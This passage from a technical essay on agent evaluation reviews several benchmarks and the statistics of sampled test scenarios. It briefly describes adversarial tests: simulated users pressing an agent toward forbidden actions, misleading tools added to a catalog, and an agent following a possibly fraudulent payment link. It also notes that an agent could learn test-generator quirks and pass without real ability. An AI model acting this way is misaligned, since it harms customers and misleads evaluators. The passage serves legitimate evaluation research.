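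The mix affects the score because long tasks are harder. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the tasks that took more than seven actions. A tester can correct for this by weighting the results. If *N<sub>h</sub>* of the *N* listed tasks belong to category *h*, and the agent passes a share *p<sub>h</sub>* of the tested tasks in that category, the estimated pass rate over the whole list is

Σ (*N<sub>h</sub>*/*N*) *p<sub>h</sub>*

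This works if the tasks within each category were chosen at random, but the estimate is rough because only two to nine tasks per category were tested. Running all 2,285 tasks may be simpler. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated customer, a run cost about 15 cents on average, so the full set would cost about $330.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49%. These scores are out of date. Keren and colleagues measured 90% and 94% for Gemini-3-Flash, each with a different simulated customer, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated.

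When scores are this high, mistakes by the simulated customer matter more. Barres and colleagues had people review 50 telecom conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. In three, the customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from succeeding, so even a perfect agent would have scored about 94%. Such mistakes were about twice as common in the retail and airline domains, where the customer has no tools and follows only written instructions.

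#### Varying the conditions of a policy

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow a company's procedures, using 167 tools in seven customer-service domains. *AgentOrca* (2025), the same group's earlier version with 663 tasks in five domains, describes the generator.

Each service has conditions under which the agent may provide it, written in words for the agent and in code for the oracle. To book a driving test, for example, the customer must be old enough and eligible for the test, and the requested time must be available. Each of these three conditions can be true or false, which gives eight combinations, and the agent should book the test only when all three are true. For each combination, GPT-4o wrote a customer's request and database entries that produce that combination. A program then ran the case to confirm the expected outcome.

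Li and colleagues call these conditions constraints, but they are policy rules and don't exclude any scenarios. Their generator therefore produces many requests that the agent should refuse, whereas the shop's 8,100 scenarios include none. To pass, an agent must make the right decision, leave the database in the right state and carry out the required checks first, so it can't pass by guessing.

The distribution is uniform at most over the truth values of the conditions. Suppose the shop used this method to test cancellations, which the agent may grant only while the order is processing. Half of the test orders would be processing, and the other half would be shipped, delivered or returned, in whatever proportions the language model produced. Since language models are poor random generators, nearly all of that second half might be shipped orders, and the agent's handling of requests to cancel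 returned orders might go untested.

AgentOrca tested models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o passed 69% of all tasks, and o1 passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones it was tested on. In another experiment on healthcare tasks, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53% when a simulated user kept trying to talk it into forbidden actions. A tester who expects persistent users should therefore add persistence to the table of variables.

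### Tasks from a manual, checked by a solver

Most companies have a manual for their staff but no table of variables. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, turn such a manual and a list of tools into tests of whether an agent follows the rules:

1. A program splits the manual into sections, and a language model looks for references between them. The result is a graph in which links connect related sections.
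2. A sampler picks a few sections. It starts with one that it has rarely used, adds sections linked to it, and sometimes starts again in another part of the manual.
3. The language model writes four tasks based on these sections. Each has a request and starting values, such as whether a product is in stock.
4. For each task, the model writes checks on the agent's tool calls, which specify the calls it must make, the calls it must not make and the order of certain calls.
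5. Separately, the model writes a formal description of the same sections, called a world model. It specifies what must be true before the agent may use each tool and what changes afterwards.
6. An SMT solver looks for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the world model disagree. The language model repairs whichever of the two seems wrong, and the solver tries again, for up to five rounds.

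In one task, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock. The agent should look up the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor. The original checks required both calls but allowed them in either order. The solver found a sequence with the two calls reversed that passed the checks but broke a rule in the world model. The language model then added a check on the order.

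The solver also looks for checks that are too strict. It searches for a sequence that the world model allows and that passes every check except one. The language model then decides whether to remove that check.

This comparison can show only that the checks and the world model agree, not that either is correct. The solver misses conflicts that appear only after more than 16 calls. It also finds no conflict if the language model misreads a rule the same way in both the checks and the world model. Anand and colleagues read all the tasks that passed and found no such misreading. This is good evidence for these tasks, but it required the human work that automation was supposed to save.

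#### The effect of discarding tasks

MANTRA generated 703 tasks from six manuals, and 285 of those tasks (41%) made it into the benchmark. Nearly all the others failed automatic validation, and Anand and colleagues removed another 12 by hand. The share of tasks kept varied widely.

| Manual | Tasks generated | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cabin safety | 164 | 43 | 26% |
| Doctor's role in a video game | 162 | 47 | 29% |
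| Company operations | 166 | 63 | 38% |
| Telecom support | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| Retail support | 75 | 44 | 59% |
| Airline support | 80 | 57 | 71% |

Discarding tasks at such different rates changes the distribution. Cabin safety made up 23% of the generated tasks but only 15% of the benchmark, while airline support rose from 11% to 20%. In general, if the generator produces scenario *y* with probability Pr[*y*] and *y* survives with probability *a*(*y*), its probability among the survivors is

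Pr[*y*] *a*(*y*) / Σ Pr[*y*′] *a*(*y*′)

where the sum is over all scenarios *y*′. The shop's draw-and-discard program stays uniform because *a*(*y*) is 1 for every valid scenario and 0 for every invalid one. MANTRA also discards tasks that may be perfectly valid, because the language model couldn't settle a conflict within five rounds.

Suppose the shop drew scenarios uniformly, then applied a filter of this kind that kept 70% of ordinary scenarios but only 30% of those with a timeout. Scenarios with a timeout would drop from 20% of the tests to about 10%, and tests that trigger the agent's serious fault would drop from 1 in 300 to 1 in 620.

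The discarded tasks are probably also the ones that agents are more likely to get wrong. Anand and colleagues observed that unresolved conflicts arise mainly where the manual is ambiguous. Agents are likely to find those passages difficult too, so the remaining tasks may make an agent look more reliable than it is. A person can resolve such conflicts in MANTRA's interface, which would keep more of the difficult tasks, but Anand and colleagues discarded those tasks.

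#### Uniform draws over a manual

MANTRA's "uniform" option applies to sections of the manual, not to scenarios. The cabin-safety manual has 121 sections, which form 7,260 possible pairs, most of them unrelated. One uniform sample combined the handling of bombs, rapid decompression, passengers with disabilities and the final descent. Anand and colleagues found such tasks unrealistic and by default used the sampler that follows links.

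A manual doesn't specify which of its rules can apply in the same situation, so a uniform draw over its sections can combine rules that can't apply together. A tester would first have to write constraints that rule out those combinations, as the shop did when it excluded cancellations of returned orders.

MANTRA's detailed checks show how agents fail. Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on each task and recorded 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of these, the agent left out a required call, most often a lookup. Calls in the wrong order accounted for only 2%. The models were mostly small, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so larger models may do better.

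### Tasks built backwards from tool calls

Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, starts with the sequence of tools that a solution would use, such as looking up a customer, finding a flight and booking it. When they chose airline tools uniformly at random, a language model judged only 6.7% of the sequences plausible.

They therefore trained an n-gram model, which chooses each tool based on the two before it. The model keeps one set of counts from sequences that the judge accepted and another from sequences that it rejected. Suppose that, after a certain pair of tools, tool A came next in 30% of accepted sequences and 10% of rejected ones, while tool B came next in 30% of accepted sequences and 60% of rejected ones. The ratio of accepted to rejected is then 3 for A and 0.5 for B. The model raises these ratios to a power (1.5 for the final sequences), which makes it about 15 times as likely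 to choose A as B. After 3,000 rounds of generating and judging, 86.7% of its sequences were plausible.

The rest of the process chooses sequences and turns them into tasks:

1. The n-gram model generates 2,000 different sequences.
2. A clustering program sorts them into groups of similar sequences and picks the most central one from each group, giving 50 sequences for the airline domain and 114 each for retail and telecom.
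3. A language model invents a customer, a request and database entries that make each sequence the right solution.
4. Programs check that the solution runs, and a test agent tries to solve the task with the help of an incomplete, shuffled list of the correct calls.
5. A language model makes the task harder and the test agent tries again.

A tester can calculate the probability that the n-gram model gives each sequence, but the clustering step makes these probabilities much less useful because a group of 200 similar sequences contributes one task, the same as a group of five. Unusual sequences at the edge of a group have almost no chance of being selected. Keren and colleagues intended this because they wanted typical patterns of tool use, but it is a drawback for a tester worried about rare failures.

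The test agent also filters tasks unevenly. Keren and colleagues tried it on tasks from the original benchmark that other researchers had already corrected. Almost every task it solved was valid, but it failed to solve a quarter of the valid airline tasks and a sixth of the valid retail tasks. If it tends to fail on the harder ones, the filter removes tasks that would challenge other agents.

For the airline domain, it would have been feasible to draw sequences uniformly and discard those the judge rejected. At an acceptance rate of 6.7%, getting 50 plausible sequences takes about 750 attempts, fewer than the 3,000 rounds of training. If the lengths were fixed in advance, the 50 sequences would be a uniform sample of those the judge accepts at each length.

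The language model judge's mistakes would matter more for uniform draws than for sequences from the trained n-gram model, because far more of the uniform draws are implausible. If the judge wrongly accepted 3% of implausible sequences and made no other mistakes, about 43% of the accepted uniform draws would be implausible, compared with about 0.5% of the accepted n-gram sequences. A low acceptance rate doesn't cause this problem when a program checks exact constraints, because the program doesn't accept sequences that violate them.

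#### Coverage and difficulty

The fall in Gemini-3-Flash's scores, from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, mixes two measures. The 0.28 is the chance of solving an airline task in all three of three runs, and the score on the original tasks by the same measure is 0.68. The single-run scores follow.

| Domain | Simulated customer | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 | 0.34 |
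| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Retail | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

These are still large drops, but broader coverage may not account for all of them. Keren and colleagues compared the new airline and retail tasks before and after the step that makes them harder, and found that this step alone lowered two agents' success rates by 36% to 55%.

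With Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, the agent's success rate fell by 53% in the airline domain and 50% in retail. If the harder tasks reduced it by 36%, everything else reduced what remained by about a quarter. If they reduced it by 55%, they explain the whole drop. This calculation is rough because it combines different experiments, but making the tasks harder on purpose accounts for most of the drop and may account for all of it.

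Part of the remainder also comes from task length rather than coverage. Solutions in the airline domain grew from an average of 2.8 tool calls to 11.4, and agents did worse on longer tasks. A fair test of coverage would compare original and new tasks of the same length, without the vague customers and decoy records.

The new tasks have more varied solutions. The 50 original airline tasks have only 30 different solution sequences, while the 50 new ones are all different. The share of distinct runs of three consecutive tools in the solutions rose from 32% to 71%. Keren and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Luna, a recent language model, to write 100 airline sequences directly. It produced 56 different ones, compared with 68 from the n-gram model at the same lengths. A broader test set is valuable even if scores don't fall, because passing on 50 different sequences is better evidence of an agent's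 ability than passing on 30.

### Looking for gaps in safety tests

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Who Tests the Testers?* how much an existing safety benchmark misses. Their system, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list sequences of tool calls that a user might plausibly cause, propose ways each could go wrong, and write concrete cases. In one case, a user asks the agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in the same email. The agent answers the right email but takes the link from a different one, which may be fraudulent.

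To decide whether a benchmark already covers such a case, Chen, Yan and colleagues turn the benchmark into a list of safety rules. A language model writes a rule for each unsafe case in the benchmark, specific enough to prevent the mistake. A program then picks a small set of rules that together prevent all these mistakes, and people remove duplicates. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and drops each new case as soon as the agent handles it safely. The uncovered rate is the share of new cases that are still unsafe after all the rules have been added.

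The SafeAudit evaluation used three agents and three benchmarks, each with four environments such as email or health. SafeAudit generated 500 cases for each environment. Across the 36 combinations of benchmark, environment and agent, the uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78%, and it was above 20% in 19 of them. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, it was below 20% in all 12 combinations.

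Chen, Yan and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered. But that rate is a share of the cases one language model wrote, and nobody knows what share of all unsafe patterns those cases represent. The rate also depends heavily on how the cases are generated. In the health environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and the same benchmark and rules, it was 70% for SafeAudit's cases but only 20% for unsafe cases that a language model wrote directly.

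The uncovered rate also changed with the number of cases in a way that suggests the cases were not drawn at random. In two environments, Chen, Yan and colleagues evaluated the first 10 cases from a fixed pool, then the first 20, and so on up to 100. The rate rose before leveling off. If the cases were independent draws from a fixed distribution, adding more would make the rate more precise but would not tend to raise it. The later cases probably differed in kind from the earlier ones.

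The rate also depends on how well the agent follows instructions, because an agent that ignores a rule remains unsafe in the cases that rule covers. The three agents in the main experiment were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. In a further test on five environments from one benchmark, the uncovered rate was 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B and 7% to 13% for GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well score lower.

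A language model also judged whether each run was safe. The main judge is 91.5% accurate, so its errors could be as large as GPT-5's entire uncovered rate. These errors could also hide real gaps, because SafeAudit drops a case the first time the judge labels it safe, and each added rule adds another chance of a wrong label. If the judge had an independent 8.5% chance of missing each unsafe run, only about 41% of the truly uncovered cases would remain after ten rules. A second judge, GPT-4.1, gave similar results overall but differed by up to 11 percentage points in individual environments.

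SafeAudit's cases are still useful as individual findings. If an agent uses the wrong payment link, its developer has a problem to fix, regardless of how likely the case is. Such findings could also suggest new variables for the shop, such as whether a second email contains a similar link.

### Balanced samples and weighted graphs

AIProbe, a testing tool for autonomous agents, describes the environment with adjustable parameters and uses Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads a sample evenly over every variable. For example, if 20 tests cover five time bands and five tool faults, each band and each fault appears in exactly four tests, and the method pairs bands with faults at random. Without constraints, each combination is equally likely to appear in any particular test, and the sample can't end up with too few old orders by chance.

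The method guarantees nothing about pairs of values, and constraints can make the balance impossible, as they do for the shop's requests and order statuses.

AIProbe also has a planner, a separate program that searches for a solution to each task. If the planner finds one and the agent fails, the agent is at fault, but if the planner finds none, the task may be impossible. This check is useful when a program draws starting conditions that nobody has looked at. τ²-bench doesn't need a planner because its generator creates each problem together with its solution, but the generator can produce only problems whose solutions somebody has written.

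IntellAgent, which tests conversational agents, uses a graph of a company's policies to guide scenario generation. According to Anand and colleagues, each policy has a weight for its complexity, and each link between policies has a weight for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. These weights are guesses unless they come from real conversations, in which case they can bring the tests closer to real use than a uniform draw would.

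### The gap between these methods and guaranteed sampling

None of these systems reports a proven bound on how far its test scenarios are from uniform, or from any other stated distribution. The table compares the five main systems.

| System | Is the domain written down? | Are the probabilities known? | What checks the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | Yes, as groups of subtasks | By category, if the choice within each was random | A program that runs the solution |
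| AgentOrca | The policy conditions, but not the data | At most for the conditions | A program that runs each case |
| MANTRA | No, only the manual | No | An SMT solver, then people |
| TASTE | The tools and the sequence lengths | For tool sequences, before clustering | A language model, programs and a test agent |
| SafeAudit | No, only the tools | No | Mainly the examples in the prompt |

Agent benchmark developers had aims that don't require a random sample. To rank models, they needed tasks that some models fail, and to audit safety, they needed cases that nobody had thought of.

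MANTRA already has much of what guaranteed sampling needs. Its world model has typed variables and formal rules that an SMT solver can process. But a language model chooses each task's starting values, and the solver only checks the resulting task. A developer could instead add constraints on the starting values, draw the values with a near-uniform sampler, and use the language model only to write the request. Each variable would need a limited range of values. The developer would also have to repair disputed tasks, because discarding them would distort the distribution again.

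## What a uniform sample says about an agent's failure rate

A hand-picked list of 300 tasks and a uniform sample of 300 scenarios cost about the same to run. If the shop's agent passes every task on the list, the tester knows that it can do those 300 tasks. If it passes every scenario in the sample, the tester can also calculate an upper limit on the share of the domain in which it fails. The calculation is the same for a domain of 8,100 scenarios as for one of 12 billion billion.

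### Confidence limits

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate over the domain. The probability that *n* independent uniform draws all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 draws all pass 4.9% of the time, and with a higher rate this happens even less often. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability is exactly 5%:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> = 0.99%

The planted fault affects 1 in 300 scenarios, or 0.33%, well below this limit. An agent with that fault and no others passes all 300 tests 37% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the agent fails in less than 1% of the domain, but weak evidence that it never pays the wrong customer. The tester needs 898 draws without a failure to bring the limit below 1 in 300.

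If some tests fail, the tester can use the Clopper-Pearson method, which is based on exact binomial probabilities. With *k* failures in *n* draws, the upper limit *p<sub>u</sub>* is the solution of

Σ (*n* choose *j*) *p<sub>u</sub>*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *p<sub>u</sub>*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup> = 0.05

where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer if the true rate were *p<sub>u</sub>*.

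| Failures in 300 draws | Measured failure rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 5% | 7.6% |

The usual textbook margin of error would be zero in the first row, which would wrongly imply that an agent with 300 passes never fails. The exact method avoids this mistake. It also gives a lower limit, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this limit is always zero when no failures occur.

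The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own sample, at least 95% of them would get an upper limit above the true failure rate. This no longer holds if a tester tries 20 versions of the agent on the same 300 scenarios and reports only the best, because one of the 20 may pass by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) solves this problem for competing prompts by dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, 5% becomes 0.25%, and the limit after 300 passes rises from 1% to 2%. The candidates must also be final before anyone looks at the test data.

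### Imperfect draws and verdicts

To allow for a near-uniform sampler's tolerance, ε, the tester must multiply the upper limit by 1 + ε. At ε = 6, the limit is about 7% after 300 passes, and lowering it to 1% takes about 2,100 passes.

The limits also assume independent draws. Suppose the 300 scenarios come in 30 batches of ten, and the scenarios in each batch are so similar that they all pass or all fail. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%. Scenarios within a batch from a real sampler are much less alike than this.

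Runs can also affect one another through the environment. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) requires that the tools in such a test carry nothing over from one run to the next and behave the same way throughout. If the shop's program doesn't restore the database after each run, a refund from one test could change the result of a later one.

Wrong verdicts change the measured rate itself. Let *a* be the share of failed runs that the oracle passes, and *b* the share of correct runs that it fails. The measured rate is then

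*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the agent fails 1% of the time, and the oracle misses 10% of failures and marks 2% of correct runs as failures. The measured failure rate is then 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. A tester can estimate *a* and *b* by checking a random sample of verdicts by hand, then solve the equation for *p*.

That correction assumes the checked verdicts include every important kind of mistake. An oracle that checks a refund's amount but not its recipient would pass all 27 of the shop's failing scenarios. It would still be right in 99.7% of the domain, so checking a few hundred random verdicts could easily miss the problem.

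### One run per scenario or several

An agent may pass a scenario in one run and fail it in the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test with business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense task and 0.10 in another. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of programming tasks. Overall scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. They varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely next word.

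The confidence limits still apply to agents whose results in the same scenario vary between runs. If each scenario has its own probability of failure, *p* is the average of these probabilities over the domain. One run on each of 300 random scenarios gives 300 independent results, each a failure with probability *p*. But single runs can't distinguish an agent that always fails in 5% of scenarios from one that fails 5% of the time in every scenario.

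Repeated runs can, but they are an inefficient way to estimate *p*. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate from *n* scenarios with *T* runs each:

σ<sub>b</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>w</sub>²/(*nT*)

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² measures how much the scenarios differ in difficulty, and σ<sub>w</sub>² measures how much the results vary between runs of the same scenario. If the total number of runs, *nT*, is fixed, the second term stays the same, and the first is smallest when every run uses a new scenario.

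The size of the loss depends on the intraclass correlation ρ = σ<sub>b</sub>²/(σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²). It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result in the same scenario, and 0 if all scenarios are equally likely to fail. The *nT* runs are worth as much as

*nT*/(1 + (*T* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 60 scenarios run five times each are worth only 100 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. One of their own formulas nevertheless treats all runs as independent, which makes the margin of error too small.

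The same choice affects the chance of finding a fault. The shop's tester has a 63% chance of triggering the planted fault by running 300 scenarios once each, but only an 18% chance by running 60 scenarios five times each. Even if the agent made the mistake in only half of its runs on the scenarios that can trigger it, the chances would be 39% with 300 scenarios and 18% with 60.

A tester who repeats runs can still get valid limits by treating each scenario as one result, for example by counting it as failed if any of its five runs fails. If none of the 60 scenarios fails, the upper limit is 4.9%. Treating the 300 runs as independent would give 1%, which is far too low. In the extreme case, all the runs use the same input. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports limits based on a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, which took about two weeks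 on eight graphics processors. Each limit applies only to its own prompt, and the 50 together give no limit for other prompts.

Repeated runs are worthwhile when new scenarios are expensive. Suppose a person must check each scenario at a cost of $8, while a run costs 50 cents. The standard formula for the best number of runs per scenario is

*T* = √((cost of a scenario/cost of a run) × σ<sub>w</sub>²/σ<sub>b</sub>²)

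With ρ = 0.5, this gives four runs. Repeats also show how reliably a known failure occurs and whether a fix has worked.

### AgentAssay

AgentAssay (Bhardwaj, 2026) is a testing program that runs the same scenario many times and compares the agent's pass rate with a required minimum. The scenario passes if the whole confidence interval for the pass rate is above the minimum, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". If the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs. After 200 runs, the interval's lower limit is just above 85%, so the scenario passes.

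AgentAssay can also stop early, using Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. A score starts at 0 and changes after every run:

- a pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118;
- a failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693.

The agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. Twenty successful runs in a row are enough to pass, and each failed run cancels out about six successful ones. The tester must use these boundaries from the start, because computing a Clopper-Pearson limit after every run and stopping as soon as the limit looks good would make the result too favorable.

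In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing needed 22 runs instead of 100. The reduction was this large because the agents passed every run. For an agent with a pass rate of exactly 90%, the test above takes a little over 50 runs on average, about half as many as a test with a fixed number of runs.

AgentAssay also compares other features of the runs, such as their length and the steps the agent took. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes in behavior 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none. But the pass rates never changed, so comparing them could not have detected anything. Bhardwaj also planted no faults, so the 86% doesn't show how many real faults the method would find.

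Bhardwaj warns that repeated runs may not be independent if the model's provider returns stored answers or updates the model during the test. Varying the random seed and finishing the test quickly reduce these risks.

The experiments used three scenarios, and the verdicts apply only to those. The shop's tester can use the same sequential test for the whole domain by drawing a new scenario for each run. The score then measures the pass rate over the domain, and the two error risks stay the same.

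### Certification over a stated distribution

Several research groups have calculated confidence limits for language models in this way. They write down a distribution of prompts, draw from it independently, and count the correct responses. They call the result a certificate, although it is a statistical limit with a known risk of error.

Chaudhary and colleagues designed a programming language, Lumos, for writing such tests. In one example, Scenic and a driving simulator produced road scenes, and two small models from 2023 and 2024 answered questions about them. Each interval below comes from 200 draws.

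| Question | Model | Correct in clear weather | Correct in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |

The differences between clear weather and rain are large enough that 200 draws easily establish them. A right turn was always possible, so Qwen2-VL's mistakes in the rain were overcautious rather than dangerous. Llava's mistakes were more serious, because its output was sometimes to drive on when a barrier was right in front of the car.

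The certificates apply to the distribution the program produces, which may not be uniform. One Lumos program builds a conversation by picking a question, then a related question, then another. If it weights every option equally at each step, it performs a random walk, which may not make all conversations equally likely. The limits are correct for that distribution, but they could be different for a uniform draw over conversations.

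Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested whether agents choose the right tool when other people can add misleading ones to the catalog. Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time from the original catalog. After ten rounds with misleading tools, the 95% upper bound on their success rate was about 20%, based on 1,000 trials. An upper bound this low is evidence that an agent is unreliable, but a tester needs a lower bound on the success rate to show that an agent is reliable.

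Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, since a wrong choice in any of the ten rounds fails the whole trial. A single round allows a fairer comparison, in which the upper limit for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, was 81% without misleading tools and 50% with them. A language model judged the choices, and its judgments matched people's in 93% of 200 checked cases. Correcting the false passes found in that check changed the main limits by at most 5 percentage points.

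Yeon and colleagues had a language model write plausible tools, taking into account what the agent had chosen in the previous round. If they had drawn tool descriptions uniformly from all possible text, almost none of the tools would have reached the agent's shortlist. But with their method each agent faces its own distribution of tools, so two agents' certificates don't describe exactly the same test. The shop avoids both problems by drawing from a table of relevant conditions before the run starts.

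For automated driving, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, asked how many runs are enough to validate a vehicle's operating domain. To conclude with confidence 1 − β that the vehicle fails from at most a share *p* of starting points, the tester needs

*N* ≥ ln β/ln(1 − *p*)

independent runs without a failure. For a share of 0.1% and 99% confidence, that is 4,603 runs. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit for zero failures, solved for the number of draws.

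Weng and colleagues also considered dividing the domain into a grid and testing every cell. With ten quantities and ten intervals for each, that would take 10 billion runs, while the number of random draws needed doesn't depend on the number of quantities. If other traffic behaves randomly, one run per cell is no longer enough. Random sampling still works if each run makes a new random draw of the traffic's behavior.

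### The failure rate in real use

Real customers produce some of the shop's 8,100 scenarios more often than others. Suppose the 27 failing scenarios make up 5% of real requests, perhaps because the payment tool often times out on old orders. The agent then fails on 1 in 20 real requests, fifteen times the uniform rate of 1 in 300. If those scenarios hardly ever occurred, the real failure rate would be far below the uniform one.

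Results for language models can change just as much from one distribution to another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer only when their stated confidence is above a threshold. The thresholds were chosen using one set of questions to keep wrong answers to 20% or less. On another set, five models were wrong on 21% to 51% of the questions they answered.

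If the shop knows the deployment distribution, it can correct for the difference with importance weights. Let *D*(*y*) be the share of real requests that match scenario *y*. A uniform sampler draws this scenario with probability 1/|*R*|, so its weight is

*w*(*y*) = *D*(*y*)/(1/|*R*|) = |*R*| *D*(*y*)

The estimated failure rate in real use is the sum of the weights of the failed draws, divided by the number of draws *n*. If the 27 failing scenarios are equally common and together make up 5% of real requests, each has a weight of 8,100 × 0.05/27 = 15. On average, 1 in 300 uniform draws fails, so the expected estimate is 15 × 1/300 = 5%, which matches the real rate.

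This is correct on average, but a single sample of 300 can be far off. It has a 37% chance of containing no failures, which gives an estimate of 0%, a 37% chance of containing one, which gives 5%, and an 18% chance of containing two, which gives 10%. With 300 scenarios drawn from real requests, the tester would see about 15 failures and get an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate.

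The problem gets worse as the weights vary more. A common measure is the effective sample size:

(Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*)²/Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*²

Suppose 90% of real requests match just 81 scenarios, or 1% of the domain. If these 81 are equally common, each has a weight of 90, and the other scenarios have an average weight of 0.1. A uniform sample of 300 contains about three of the common scenarios, so it estimates the failure rate on real requests about as precisely as four draws from those requests would.

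If no test fails, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are, so the tester needs an upper limit on the failure rate. The failure rate in real use can't exceed the uniform rate times the largest weight. In the 5% example, an upper limit of 1% on the uniform rate therefore guarantees only that the agent fails with less than 15% of customers.

The shop may not know the weights. It could find from its logs that 10% of requests concern returned orders, 10% concern the oldest orders, 1% hit a timeout, and 1% come from customers who share a name. If these conditions were independent, one request in a million would trigger the fault. But if half of the refunds for the oldest returned orders hit a timeout, the fault would be 50 times as common. The tester needs the frequency of the combination, and the logs may contain too few such requests to estimate it.

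A second sample, drawn directly from logged requests, is therefore better for estimating the failure rate in real use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of drawing such a sample, using DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 tests from one dataset, simple random sampling found about 17 failures on average. A method that favored reviews the model classified with low confidence found 85, but its results must be weighted to correct the estimate. Simple random sampling was among the best methods for measuring the model's accuracy.

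The uniform sample remains useful because it includes situations that are rare or absent in the logs. It also doesn't depend on how customers behaved last month. If the shop starts accepting returns after two years, or fraudsters learn which requests confuse the agent, the deployment distribution changes and the tester has to recalculate the weights.

### Fresh draws and memorization

If a test's tasks are public, a model may have seen them in training, and its score then partly measures memory. A tester with a sampler can draw new scenarios for every test. An agent that had memorized the 295 or so different scenarios in an earlier sample of 300 would recognize about 11 in a new sample of 300. If it would otherwise fail 5% of the time, memorization would lower its measured failure rate to no less than 4.8%. In a domain with 12 billion billion scenarios, it would almost certainly recognize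 none.

The shop's domain offers less protection because a developer could train the agent on all 8,100 scenarios. The random seed also has to stay secret, since anyone who has the generator and the seed can reproduce the test. The tester should choose the seed after the developer delivers the final version of the agent, and can publish the seed afterward so others can check the result.

Fresh draws don't prevent an agent from learning patterns that all the scenarios share. When two customers have the same name, the shop's program always puts the wrong one first. An agent trained on many such scenarios could learn to pick the second record. It would then pass every new test but pay the wrong person whenever the right record came first. The tester can prevent this by making the order of the records a variable and occasionally using scenarios from a generator that someone else wrote. The agent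 might also learn to recognize the style of the model that plays the customers.

New scenarios also make it harder to tell whether an agent has improved. If two versions each fail about 5% of the time on separate samples of 300, the difference between their measured rates has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The tester can avoid much of this noise by waiting until both versions are final, then running them on the same fresh sample. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for such comparisons, which uses only the scenarios where the two versions get different results. Suppose the new version passes ten scenarios that the old one failed, and fails two that the old one passed. The difference is 2.7 percentage points, less than the margin for separate samples, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

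## Rare catastrophic failures

A test of 300 scenarios can miss a catastrophic failure for three reasons. The failure may happen in only a few scenarios, none of which are in the sample, and uniform sampling helps a little with this. It may be possible in any scenario but happen in only one run out of many thousands, so uniform sampling can reveal it only through a large number of runs. Or it may happen only in situations that the tester left out of the domain, which uniform sampling never reaches.

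### How many draws a rare failure takes

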